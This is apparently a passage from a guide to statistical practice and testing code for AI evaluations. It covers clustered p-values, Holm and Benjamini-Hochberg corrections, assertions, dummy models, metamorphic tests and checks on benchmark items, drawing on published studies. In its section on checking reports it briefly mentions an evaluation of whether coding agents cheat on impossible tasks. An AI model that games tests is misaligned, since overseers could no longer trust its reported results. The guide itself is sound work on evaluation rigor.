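Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how clustering can decide whether a result looks significant. Kwon planted one defect in each of eight code files and tested several versions of a review process that uses language models, running each version three times on every file. The models found the defect in 14 of 24 runs when they reviewed the file in a single pass, and in 22 of 24 when they made a second pass over their own findings.

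A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it treats the 24 runs of each version as independent. Runs of the same version on the same file tended to agree. Across the four versions in the study, all three runs succeeded or all three failed in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version.

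| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Two passes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Kwon therefore used a permutation test with the file as the unit. If the second pass made no difference, each file's difference would be equally likely to favour either version. Three files are tied, and the other five all favour two passes. The signs of those five differences can be combined in $2^5 = 32$ ways. Only the all-positive and all-negative combinations give a total difference as large as 8 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

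If Kwon had run every file 30 times and the same five had favoured two passes, the p-value would still be 0.0625. Extra runs could lower it only by revealing a difference in one of the three tied files, where both versions had found the defect every time. If no file favours the other version, at least six files must differ to reach significance, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. Kwon calculates that a study would need 12 to 25 files to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

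The data also suggest that the second pass didn't cause most of the gap. The two-pass version had already found the defect in 20 runs after its first pass, even though its stored prompts up to that point were identical to the one-pass version's. The second pass found the defect in two more runs. Kwon chose the permutation test after seeing the results and published both p-values, noting that the corrected one does not show that a second pass has no effect.

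### Many comparisons

If two models are identical and evaluators compare them with 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Two other procedures find more real differences. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among all findings.

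Suppose Models A and B have been compared on five categories of harm, with the p-values below. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/5$, takes the largest one that is at or below its threshold, and counts it and all smaller p-values as findings.

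| p-value | Holm threshold | Finding? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

The uncorrected threshold gives four findings, Benjamini-Hochberg three, Holm two and Bonferroni one. Holm suits a report whose headline would be wrong if even one finding were false. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a screen of many categories that will be followed by further tests, so that a few false leads do little harm. Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, while Holm is valid under any dependence between tests.

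Both procedures guard against false alarms, but in safety work a missed danger can be worse. If the third category is biological weapons and B complies more often there, a non-significant result under Holm's procedure is a poor reason to ignore the difference. The evaluators can test that category again with new prompts.

Kwon's study made four comparisons. Holm's procedure alone raises the smallest p-value from 0.017 to 0.068, even if all the runs are independent. Correcting for clustering as well brings the smallest p-value to 0.25.

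The procedures are short enough to program by hand but easy to get slightly wrong. Software often reports adjusted p-values, which evaluators compare directly with 0.05. Kwon's script first tests itself on the p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, for which Holm gives 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. A program that multiplies them by 4, 3, 2 and 1 but doesn't stop adjusted values from decreasing as the raw p-values rise will return 0.04 for the last one, and so report the weakest result as significant and two stronger ones as not significant.

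Comparing $k$ models in pairs takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so ten models need 45. Abbas and colleagues describe robust comparison of more than two models as an unsolved difficulty and blame exponential growth in the number of pairs, but the growth is quadratic. *evalci* compares every pair and corrects for all of them, including those the user doesn't plan to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a single test of whether any of the models differ, which is equivalent to the paired test when there are only two.

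### The best and worst of several models

Reports often give the gap between the highest and lowest model scores. This spread is almost always above zero, even for identical models, and its expected size grows as more models are compared. If each score has an independent, roughly normal error with standard error $\sigma$, the expected spread is $1.13\sigma$ for two identical models, $2.06\sigma$ for four and $3.08\sigma$ for ten. Evaluators therefore have to compare the observed spread with its null distribution, the distribution of spreads that identical models would produce.

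Zhang and colleagues tested four models' refusals on prompts written in lookalike characters. On 100 harmful prompts, the models refused 91%, 91%, 93% and 99%, a spread of 8 points. They then simulated four identical models 20,000 times, at first giving every prompt the same chance of refusal. The typical spread was 5 points, and 12% of the simulations had a spread of at least 8 points, so the observed spread looked like noise.

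But some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and the models all answered the same ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a second simulation in which each prompt's chance of refusal was the share of the four models that had refused it. A prompt that every model refuses adds nothing to the spread, so the typical spread fell to 4 points and only 3% of simulations reached 8. They withdrew their earlier conclusion and now call the models barely distinguishable on this measure.

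Even the 3% may be too low. Four verdicts give only a rough estimate of a prompt's difficulty, and a prompt that all four models refused gets a 100% chance of refusal in the simulation even if its true chance is 90%. If the models were identical, this method would understate the random variance by a quarter on average. Zhang and colleagues call their method conservative because real disagreements between the models widen the simulated spread, but having only four verdicts per prompt narrows it.

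An ordinary test of the two extreme models gives p = 0.02. That p-value would be valid if the researchers had picked them in advance, but this pair is the most extreme of six possible pairs.

### Missing error bars and selective reporting

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review doesn't report how many of those used the right unit of analysis. Miller notes that Meta's technical report on Llama 3 included confidence intervals, but that those for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored clustering.

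A correct interval can still mislead if researchers publish only their best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous models' answers, let some companies test many versions privately and choose which scores to publish. They also found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average, just as the best of 20 sets of judge instructions looks better than it is. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

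Researchers can also select among analyses. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, in which choosing a different model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

### What code can and cannot check

If an evaluation has 1,000 responses to 200 prompts, a program can check that the bootstrap resamples prompts and not responses. It can also duplicate every response, which leaves a confidence interval clustered by prompt unchanged but shrinks a naive one by about 30%. For a paired comparison, the program can require the two models' prompt identifiers to match row by row. It can also stop if the number of p-values in the multiple-comparisons correction differs from the number of tests in the written plan.

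These checks depend on what the evaluators have recorded. If two prompts are paraphrases but have unrelated identifiers, the program will treat them as separate clusters. It also can't count analyses that someone tried and deleted. If the evaluators run 20 independent analyses comparing identical models and save only the one with the lowest p-value, that value will be 0.03 or less 46% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests in the saved script won't change the p-value, because the script contains only one test.

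Even a careful study allows many possible analyses. Gringras's plan lists 29 choices that the researcher could have made differently, and with just two options each they would allow more than 500 million analyses. Gringras ran 384 combinations in an exploratory analysis. Gringras also describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". A preregistered plan lets readers see where the published analysis departs from the one the researchers chose before they had data, but it doesn't record discarded attempts.

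## Writing assertions and tests with known answers

Nobody knows Model A's true compliance rate in advance, but the evaluators know other facts about their data. They sent 1,000 calls to each model, so each model should have 1,000 records, and no response should appear twice. An assertion checks such a fact every time the program runs. A test with a known answer runs the code on artificial input, such as a set of responses that are all refusals, for which the evaluators can work out the correct result by hand.

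### Assertions in pipeline order

The Python code below works on a table named `calls`, with one row for each call to Models A and B. An `assert` statement stops the program if its condition is false.

```python
# After the model calls
assert len(calls) == 2 * 200 * 5
assert calls["response_id"].is_unique
assert (calls["served_model"] == calls["model"].map(EXPECTED_NAME)).all()
assert (calls["prompt_text"] == calls["prompt_id"].map(PROMPTS)).all()
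```

The first line checks the number of calls, and the second checks that every response has its own identifier. The third compares the model name that the provider returned with the one the evaluators expected. This matters most with an alias such as `mistral-large-latest`, because the provider can point it at a newer model during a study. The fourth line checks that each call contains the prompt its identifier refers to. The last three checks can run after ten calls, before the evaluators have paid for the other 1,990.

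The program then looks up each prompt's harm category in a second table. This operation, called a join, matches rows by a shared key, which here is the prompt's identifier.

```python
# After adding each prompt's category of harm
joined = calls.merge(categories, on="prompt_id", how="left")
assert len(joined) == len(calls)
assert joined["response_id"].is_unique
assert joined["category"].notna().all()
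```

If the second table lists a prompt under two categories, the join duplicates all of that prompt's responses. If the table lacks a prompt, an "inner" join drops its responses without a warning, while the "left" join used here keeps them with a blank category. A row count can miss these errors, because an inner join that drops one prompt and duplicates another still returns 2,000 rows. The check for unique identifiers catches that case.

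```python
# After scoring
VERDICTS = {"complied", "refused", "unreadable", "blocked", "network_error"}
assert set(joined["verdict"]) <= VERDICTS
failed = joined["verdict"].isin({"unreadable", "network_error"})
assert failed.groupby([joined["model"], joined["provider"]]).mean().max() < 0.02

# After aggregation
assert by_category["responses"].sum() == len(joined)
assert (joined["verdict"] == "network_error").sum() == log_counts["network_error"]

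# Before subtracting A's average verdicts from B's, prompt by prompt
assert list(a_means["prompt_id"]) == list(b_means["prompt_id"])
```

The 2% limit on failures would stop the program at Model A, where 10% of the calls failed. The limit has to apply to each arm (each combination of model, wrapper and provider) because an average can hide a bad one. Gringras called Gemini through three providers, and 108 of the 6,245 multiple-choice responses (1.7%) were unreadable, which would pass. But the rate was 3.0% through OpenRouter and 0.6% through each of the other two. The OpenRouter calls had an output limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers. Gringras had planned a limit of 2,048 tokens for wrapped models and attributes the lower one to a configuration error. An assertion comparing the stored settings with the plan would have caught this error.

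The second check after aggregation compares the verdicts with a separate log of network errors. Without this check, the code could count Model A's 100 failed calls as refusals and still pass the check on totals, because 800 refusals and 200 compliances also add up to 1,000. The final assertion checks that A's and B's tables of average verdicts list the prompts in the same order.

### The wrong Gemini and the repeated rows

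Two of these assertions address faults in Gringras's study. Gringras discarded 2,000 Gemini records, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. These were all of Gemini's results on the sycophancy test (500 questions in each of four setups), so the study has no sycophancy result for Gemini 3 Pro. If the provider returned the true model name, the third assertion would have stopped the run at the first response from the wrong model. The fourth would have caught the 66 GPT-5.2 records that contained another question's prompt.

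The other fault is duplicate rows in a validation file. Gringras had a second judge model rescore a sample of the first judge's verdicts. The resulting file has 3,975 rows but covers only 3,496 responses, of which 398 appear twice, 36 appear three times and three appear four times. The repeats came from the first judge's file, which has 19,856 rows for 12,000 responses. Gringras reports that the judges agreed on 94.7% of rows, which counts repeated responses more than once. For six of the repeated responses, the first judge's labels conflict with each other.

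The duplicates also made it hard to establish what the second judge had read. For 61 rows, looking up the response by its identifier gives a different text from looking it up by model, setup and question. The rows don't record which request produced them, and 905 rows match more than one request, so Gringras could only partly reconstruct the history. Checking for duplicates when the program wrote the file would have taken one line of code.

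Repeated rows can be legitimate, for example when a judge scores each response twice. In that case, the program should require each row to have a unique combination of response, judge and attempt.

### Dummy models and simulated data

A dummy model is a few lines of code that return a fixed response in place of a real model's answer. The rest of the pipeline runs as usual. The table assumes 1,000 calls with harmful prompts and 1,000 with benign ones.

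| Dummy model | Correct result | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% compliance on both sets, harm gap of 0 | The scorer does not recognise the refusal |
| Complies with everything | 100% compliance on both sets, harm gap of 0 | The scorer's default verdict is "refused" |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 0% on harmful, 100% on benign, harm gap of 1 | The code has swapped the two prompt files |
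| Complies with 50 of the 200 harmful prompts | 25% on harmful prompts | The code drops or repeats some prompts |
| Returns only network errors | No rate | The code counts failed calls as refusals |

The last dummy is easy to forget. Its compliance rate is undefined, so a program that prints 0% has a bug.

Real models can sometimes serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues measured how well four models could decode disguised requests, and included two encodings that none of the models could read. The measured ability was correctly 0.00 for both, even though the models refused nearly all of these requests. A measure that counted refusals as evidence of understanding would have failed this test.

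Evaluators can test a confidence interval by simulating data with a true rate they choose. Dummy models that always give the same answer can't test one, since they produce no variation to measure. The code below simulates 1,000 evaluations with a true compliance rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, then counts how many of the 95% intervals contain 20%.

```python
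hits = 0
for _ in range(1000):
    p = rng.beta(0.2, 0.8, size=200)                # one compliance rate per prompt
    y = rng.binomial(1, p[:, None], size=(200, 5))  # five responses to each prompt
    low, high = interval(y)                         # the function under test
    hits += low <= 0.20 <= high
assert 920 <= hits <= 975
```

About 950 of a correct function's intervals should contain the true rate. A function that treats the 1,000 responses as independent makes its intervals too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, so only about 740 of them contain the true rate. But a programmer who believes the responses are independent will probably simulate them that way too, and then the faulty function will pass.

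Shuffling the labels gives a test with a known answer and requires no simulation. The evaluators can randomly swap the names of Models A and B on each prompt, keeping each model's five responses together, and rerun the comparison several thousand times. The names no longer mean anything, so about 5% of the runs should give a p-value below 0.05. If B complies 25% of the time and its results correlate with A's as in the earlier paired example, a test that treats all 2,000 responses as independent would give a p-value below 0.05 in about 8% of runs. The excess is small because the errors from ignoring clustering and pairing nearly cancel. With only a hundred shuffles, the evaluators could not distinguish 8% from 5%.

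In a property-based test, the programmer states a property that must always hold, such as that a compliance rate is either between 0 and 1 or undefined. A tool then generates hundreds of random tables to look for one that violates the property, including cases that few people would think to write down, such as a table in which every call to Model B failed.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks a known relation between two answers, so it works without knowing the correct answer. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) treats metamorphic testing as a kind of property-based testing and lists six classes of relation. The table gives an example of each for evaluation code.

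| Class | Change to the input | Required effect | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutative | Shuffle the rows of Model A's results | None | The code matches A with B by row position |
| Invertive | Swap the names of Models A and B | The difference changes sign and the p-value stays the same | The code runs a one-sided test by mistake |
| Inclusive | Add a third model | A's and B's rates stay the same | The code scales scores by the best model |
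| Exclusive | Delete all network errors | A's compliance rate stays at 22.2% | The denominator includes failed calls |
| Additive | Add one point to every score from a judge | The average rises by one point | The code cuts off scores above a maximum |
| Multiplicative | Double every weight | A weighted average stays the same | The code divides by the number of items instead of the total weight |

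*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 relations, including one that permutes the class labels. For a multiple-choice benchmark, this could mean reordering the answer options, updating the answer key and stored responses to match, and checking that accuracy does not change. This test would have exposed the bug in the code for the BBQ benchmark that looked for the "unknown" answers at fixed positions.

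Most of the relations in the table change the dataset as a whole. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) distinguishes these coarse-grained changes from fine-grained ones, which alter each item. Fine-grained changes are useful for testing a scorer. For example, replacing "B" with "(B)" in a response should not change the verdict, and the ScienceQA scorer that rejected bracketed letters would have failed this test.

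Duplicating every record is another useful change, because it shrinks an ordinary standard error but not a clustered one. Gringras used ordinary standard errors for all 54 comparisons in the first version of a chart covering 18 variants of the main analysis. Clustering them by question made 13 non-significant results significant. Clustered intervals can be narrower when both sides of a comparison use the same questions, because much of the variation between questions cancels.

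### Doubling the weights in METR's model

The penalty that METR left in its time-horizon code by mistake shows how a metamorphic test can find an error in a formula. METR meant to maximise the weighted log-likelihood $L$, but its code maximised $C \cdot L - \beta^2$. Doubling every weight turns $L$ into $2L$. The $h$ and $\beta$ that maximise $L$ also maximise $2L$, so a maximum-likelihood fit must not change. With the penalty, doubling the weights gives

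$$C \cdot 2L - \beta^2 = (2C) \cdot L - \beta^2$$

The weights do not affect the penalty, so doubling them has the same effect as raising $C$ from 10 to 20. The fit changes and the test fails.

A small example shows the size of the change. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 1. Half of the tasks take 22 minutes and the other half take 2 hours 43 minutes, which are $e$ times shorter and longer than an hour. The model succeeds on 73.1% of the short tasks and 26.9% of the long ones, exactly as the logistic curve predicts. If the weights add up to 10, the penalised fit satisfies

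$$10\,C\,\big(0.731 - \sigma(\beta)\big) = 2\beta$$

| Method | Fitted β, original weights | Fitted β, doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty with C = 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Penalty with C = 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Penalty with C = 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test itself is short:

```python
h1, b1 = fit(lengths, successes, weights)
h2, b2 = fit(lengths, successes, 2 * weights)
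assert abs(h2 / h1 - 1) < 0.001
assert abs(b2 / b1 - 1) < 0.001
```

The last line is needed because these tasks lie symmetrically around one hour, so the penalty flattens the curve without moving the horizon. On METR's real data, the horizon would have moved too. The penalty's effect is roughly proportional to $1/C$, so doubling the weights removes about half of it. A horizon that fell by 20% after METR's correction would have fallen by about 10% in this test. With METR's current value of $C = 100{,}000$, the change is far below the tolerance and the test passes.

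Some similar tests could have missed the mistake. A test that converts task lengths from minutes to hours and checks that the horizon is divided by 60 would pass even with the penalty, because $\beta$ does not depend on the unit. Doubling the weights would also have no effect if the code first rescaled them to a fixed total. Duplicating every task works, but less well, because METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. Twice as many tasks therefore give only $\sqrt{2}$ times the total weight, which is equivalent to raising $C$ from 10 to about 14.

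### Finding bad questions from response patterns

A question with a wrong answer key can pass all of these checks, because the code processes it correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for such questions in the results of many models. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where $X_j$ is 1 if a model answers question $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Models that get a question right should tend to have higher total scores $S$, so the item-total correlation should be positive:

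$$r_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

Suppose four models have total scores of 40, 60, 80 and 90, and only the two weakest get a certain question right. The correlation between total score and getting that question right is −0.91, which suggests that the answer key is wrong or that the scorer rejects the way stronger models write the answer.

Truong and colleagues derive this expectation from the common practice of reporting a single average score. If the total score contains all the information about a model's ability $\theta$, the chance of answering question $j$ correctly must be $\sigma(\theta - z_j)$, where $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. Under this model, the chance of success on every question rises with ability, so no two questions can be negatively correlated across models. They also use two statistics based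 on pairs of questions. One averages the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the continuous abilities behind two right-or-wrong results. The other compares a question's covariances with other questions to the amount expected from sampling noise.

One study ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had experts review the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, a precision of 84%. The flaws included ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to the cent. The experts also found 16 flawed GSM8K questions that an earlier review had missed.

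The 84% is the highest of nine results and should be compared with the share of flawed questions in an unselected sample. Truong and colleagues had people check the first 100 questions of GSM8K, not selected by the statistics, and about 30 were flawed, 28 of them because of grading. Reviewers checking 50 random GSM8K questions might therefore have found about 15 flawed ones. Precision also doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method misses, and on GSM8K each statistic missed some that the others found.

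One of the benchmarks, AIR-Bench, tests safety. One of its flagged prompts asks for a negative stereotype of a woman, using the slang word "bird" for her. Models that took the word literally wrote stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

Few evaluators have enough data to use this method. Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. If every model refuses a prompt, its results don't vary and its correlation is undefined. This will happen with many harmful prompts. Mixing harmful and benign prompts also breaks the assumption that all the prompts measure a single ability. A model that refuses more often will do better on the harmful prompts and worse on the benign ones, so good prompts can have negative correlations. Evaluators should compute the statistics separately for harmful and benign prompts.

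### Checking the report

Copying correct results into a report by hand can introduce errors. The safest method is to have a script read the stored results and write every number, table and chart into the report. Before publication, the evaluators delete all the script's outputs, run it again and compare the new version with the draft.

The script should start from stored responses, because calling the models again often gives different ones. Zhang and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely token every time, which should make the output repeatable, but when they repeated a run, only 12 to 58% of responses were identical and 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. If the evaluators regenerated a number by calling the models again, they couldn't tell a copying error from this variation.

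Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety tests, appeared in May with incorrect numbers for Impossible Tasks, an evaluation of whether a coding agent cheats when it has no honest way to finish a task. Anthropic published the correct numbers on 5 August in an addendum for a later model but didn't fix the original until 2 September, so the two documents gave different results for four weeks. The changelog doesn't include the cause of the error. If both documents had drawn on one file of results, correcting that file and rebuilding them would have fixed both.

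The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a wider range of mistakes. A chart for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1 showed scores on the public test set instead of the semi-private one. The text also stated that the company had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set, but the training data actually came from a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The original chart may therefore have shown scores on questions that the model had trained on. Other mistakes included a wrong figure number in a caption and a reference to Opus 4 instead of Opus 4.5. A script could check figure numbers and model names, but correcting the statement about training data required someone who knew what the data contained.

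Regenerating a chart does not help if the mistake is in the code that draws it. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" gives that model the highest score, 80.0%. The title and context suggest it shows how often the models were honest, so the caption is probably backwards. A chart of hallucination rates in the same document seems to have the same problem. Evaluators can catch this by running a dummy model that always answers honestly through the whole pipeline, including the chart. Its dishonesty rate should be 0%, so a bar at 100% would reveal the mistake.

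Readers can check some published numbers without the original data. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, and the first two determine the third. The program statcheck extracts these numbers from articles and recalculates the p-value. *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) applied it to more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. About half of the articles checked contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and about one in eight contained a mismatch that could change whether a result was significant. A mismatch isn't always an error, since the researchers may have adjusted the p-value for multiple comparisons. Statcheck also cannot detect a wrong analysis if the researchers reported it consistently.

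AI papers rarely report statistics in such a uniform format, but simple arithmetic can still reveal inconsistencies. Truong and colleagues report that a language model identified the flawed questions among those first 100 in GSM8K with 98% precision. Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are flawed. With 30 flawed questions, it can't be 98%, because a single false flag lowers it to at most 30 out of 31, or 96.8%. Perhaps the 98% is accuracy, meaning that the model classified 98 of the 100 questions correctly.

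### What assertions miss

An assertion only checks a condition that somebody thought of. When Gringras's parser mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer, it returned "incorrect", which is one of the allowed verdicts, so an assertion that checked for allowed values would have passed.

Evaluators can also choose a limit after seeing the data. If they learn that 10% of Model A's calls failed and then set the limit at 12%, the check will pass whether or not the failures matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set all their limits using the same 200 prompts that produced their results. One check withheld a result if removing responses that only repeated the prompt changed the harm gap too much. Across 27 combinations of model and encoding, those with larger gaps were less likely to pass (correlation −0.49). Large gaps are evidence against the paper's claim that encoding shrinks them, so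 the check tended to discard unfavourable evidence. The researchers kept the check because removing it would have let in results in which most of the refusal verdicts were spurious. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing the limits into the specification before the run and recording any later change.

A check may also exist without ever running. Zhang and colleagues had written, tested and documented the check for repeated text, but the program that produced the results did not call it. They could not have applied it to one table at first, because it needs the verdict on every benign prompt and the code had not saved those verdicts. Their files did not record which checks a number had passed. Starting Python with the option `-O` also removes every `assert` statement, so an important check should raise an error explicitly.

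The same team found a control that ran but could not work. It subtracted 0.654, the score a classifier could reach from prompt length alone, from whatever quantity it received. This made sense for other classifier scores, but the code also applied it to differences in refusal rates, which are on another scale. Differences below 0.654 became negative, so the code withheld all of them, and for a while nobody noticed that the control had never tested the data.

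To protect against these failures, the program can store the names of the checks that each result has passed, and the report script can stop if a check is missing. Programmers can also test each check on one record that should pass and one that should fail, because a check that passes or fails both is useless.

### Measuring a test suite with planted bugs

Programmers can use mutation testing to find out what a set of tests would miss. They plant bugs in the code and count how many make at least one test fail. A tool usually makes the changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a line, and runs all the tests after each one. Some changes don't affect any result, so programmers should leave them out of the count.

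*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) used this method to assess 19 metamorphic relations for a forecasting program. The relations caught 29 of 44 planted bugs, or 66%. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 78%. The relations also revealed eight issues in the real program, which was already in use and had passed the standard training and validation process.

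Programmers more often measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. But a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) compared fuzzers, programs that try to make software fail by feeding it generated inputs. HasteFuzz did very well on code coverage but found fewer bugs than others, and AFL found more bugs than AFL++ despite covering less code.

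Planted bugs also show which kinds of test are missing. The table lists six bugs in the code for Models A and B and shows which of the checks described so far would detect each one, if the simulated data contain no failed calls and list both models' results in the same order.

| Planted bug | Assertions | Dummy models | Simulated data | Metamorphic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide compliances by all calls, including network errors | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
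| Drop prompts that have no category | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Treat all responses as independent | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Match A's results with B's by row position | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Label a chart of refusal rates as compliance rates | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Score every response over 500 words as compliance | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

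No single kind of check finds more than three of the six bugs. Every check misses the last bug because the dummy models give short answers and the simulation produces verdicts instead of text. To catch it, the evaluators would have to add a dummy model that refuses at length, or read real responses alongside their verdicts.

A score on planted bugs is only informative if the bugs resemble real ones. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* warns that performance on artificial bugs may not reflect performance on real ones, but adds that real bugs are laborious to collect. *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) has since collected 770 real bugs from 105 AI software projects and reproduced 652 of them. The collection covers AI software in general rather than evaluation code specifically, and it probably contains too few silent errors because it can only include bugs that somebody noticed. Evaluators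 can supplement it by reintroducing bugs they have already fixed in their own code and checking that each one makes a test fail.

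## Using types and static analysis

Assertions and tests find faults when the program runs. A type checker can find some earlier, because it reads the code without running it and reports each place where a function receives the wrong kind of data. Python has several type checkers, including Microsoft's pyright, but its built-in types are too broad for a checker to catch most of the faults in evaluation code. A proportion, a percentage and a p-value all have the type `float`, so evaluators have to define narrower types themselves.

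### Three small types

Suppose one function stores Model A's compliance rate as a fraction, 0.222, and another stores Model B's as a percentage, 25.0. The code below gives fractions and percentages different types.

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Proportion:
    value: float      # 0.222

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Percentage:
    value: float      # 22.2

def gap(a: Proportion, b: Proportion) -> float:
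    return b.value - a.value

gap(Proportion(0.222), Percentage(25.0))   # the type checker reports an error
```

Python ignores these labels when it runs the program. Without the type checker, the last line returns 24.8, which a reader could take for a gap of 24.8 percentage points when the real gap is 2.8. The same confusion can disable an assertion. If a programmer writes the 2% limit on failed calls as `rate < 2` and the rate is a proportion, the condition is always true.

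Types for tables work in the same way. Model A's responses fill a `ResponseTable` with 1,000 rows, and a function that averages the five verdicts for each prompt turns it into a `PromptTable` with 200 rows. If the standard error function accepts only a `PromptTable`, nobody can accidentally pass it the individual responses and get 1.26 points instead of 2.19. A programmer could still give a table the wrong type, so the code that creates a `PromptTable` should also check that no prompt identifier occurs twice.

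#### A verdict with three values

A true-or-false field cannot represent a missing measurement, so Zhang and colleagues' code recorded unmeasured decoding ability as "false". They found that a whole band of their results came from this default, and they changed every such field to allow "yes", "no" or "not measured".

Using Python's `None` for missing values is not enough, because the condition `if not complied` is true for both `None` and `False`. An ordinary enumeration (a type with a fixed list of values) has the opposite problem, because every value counts as true in `if verdict`, including "no". The version below stops the program if code uses a verdict directly as a condition.

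```python
class Verdict(Enum):
    YES = "yes"
    NO = "no"
    NOT_MEASURED = "not measured"

    def __bool__(self):
        raise TypeError("compare with YES, NO or NOT_MEASURED")
```

The program also needs a rule for combining verdicts. Suppose the evaluators want to know whether Model A complied with a prompt at least once in five attempts. The answer is yes if any verdict is yes, no if all five are no, and "not measured" otherwise.

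| Five attempts at one prompt | Three-valued answer | Answer if missing counts as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 complied, 3 refused, 1 failed call | Yes | Yes |
| 5 refused | No | No |
| 4 refused, 1 failed call | Not measured | No |

Model A's 100 failed calls could leave up to 100 of the 200 prompts in the last row. Code that allows only two values would report all of them as safe.

The third value marks a measurement as missing, but someone still has to take the measurement. Zhang and colleagues had to rerun all four models to measure whether each could decode the benign requests. Decoding ability on harmful and benign requests differed by at most 0.02 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding, and by 0.10 in the other, so poor comprehension did not explain the refusals.

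Types would catch some of the six planted bugs from the previous section. `PromptTable` would catch the code that treats all responses as independent. Giving refusal rates and compliance rates separate types, and taking the chart's label from the type, would prevent the mislabelled chart. But no type would catch the scorer that counts every response over 500 words as compliance, because it returns a valid verdict.

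### A grammar that rejects leakage

A type can also record where data came from. Roth's software for Python and R uses this to prevent leakage. It replaces the usual machine-learning functions with eight operations. Roth calls the system a grammar because it defines which sequences of operations are valid.

| Operation | What it does | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | Divides a table into training, validation and test data | Any table |
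| `cv` | Sets up cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as validation data | Training data, alone or with validation data |
| `prepare` | Normalizes columns, encodes categories and fills in missing values | Training or validation data |
| `fit` | Trains a model | Training or validation data, or the output of `cv` or `prepare` |
| `predict` | Applies a model | Any table |
| `evaluate` | Scores a model, as often as the researcher likes | Training or validation data |
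| `explain` | Reports which columns matter to the model | Any table, or none |
| `assess` | Gives the final score | Test data, once |

Four constraints apply to these operations:

1. A researcher can assess each test set only once.
2. Preparation happens after the split, and separately in each round of cross-validation.
3. Each operation accepts only suitable inputs, so `fit` rejects test data and `evaluate` requires a trained model.
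4. `fit` rejects any table that did not come from `split`.

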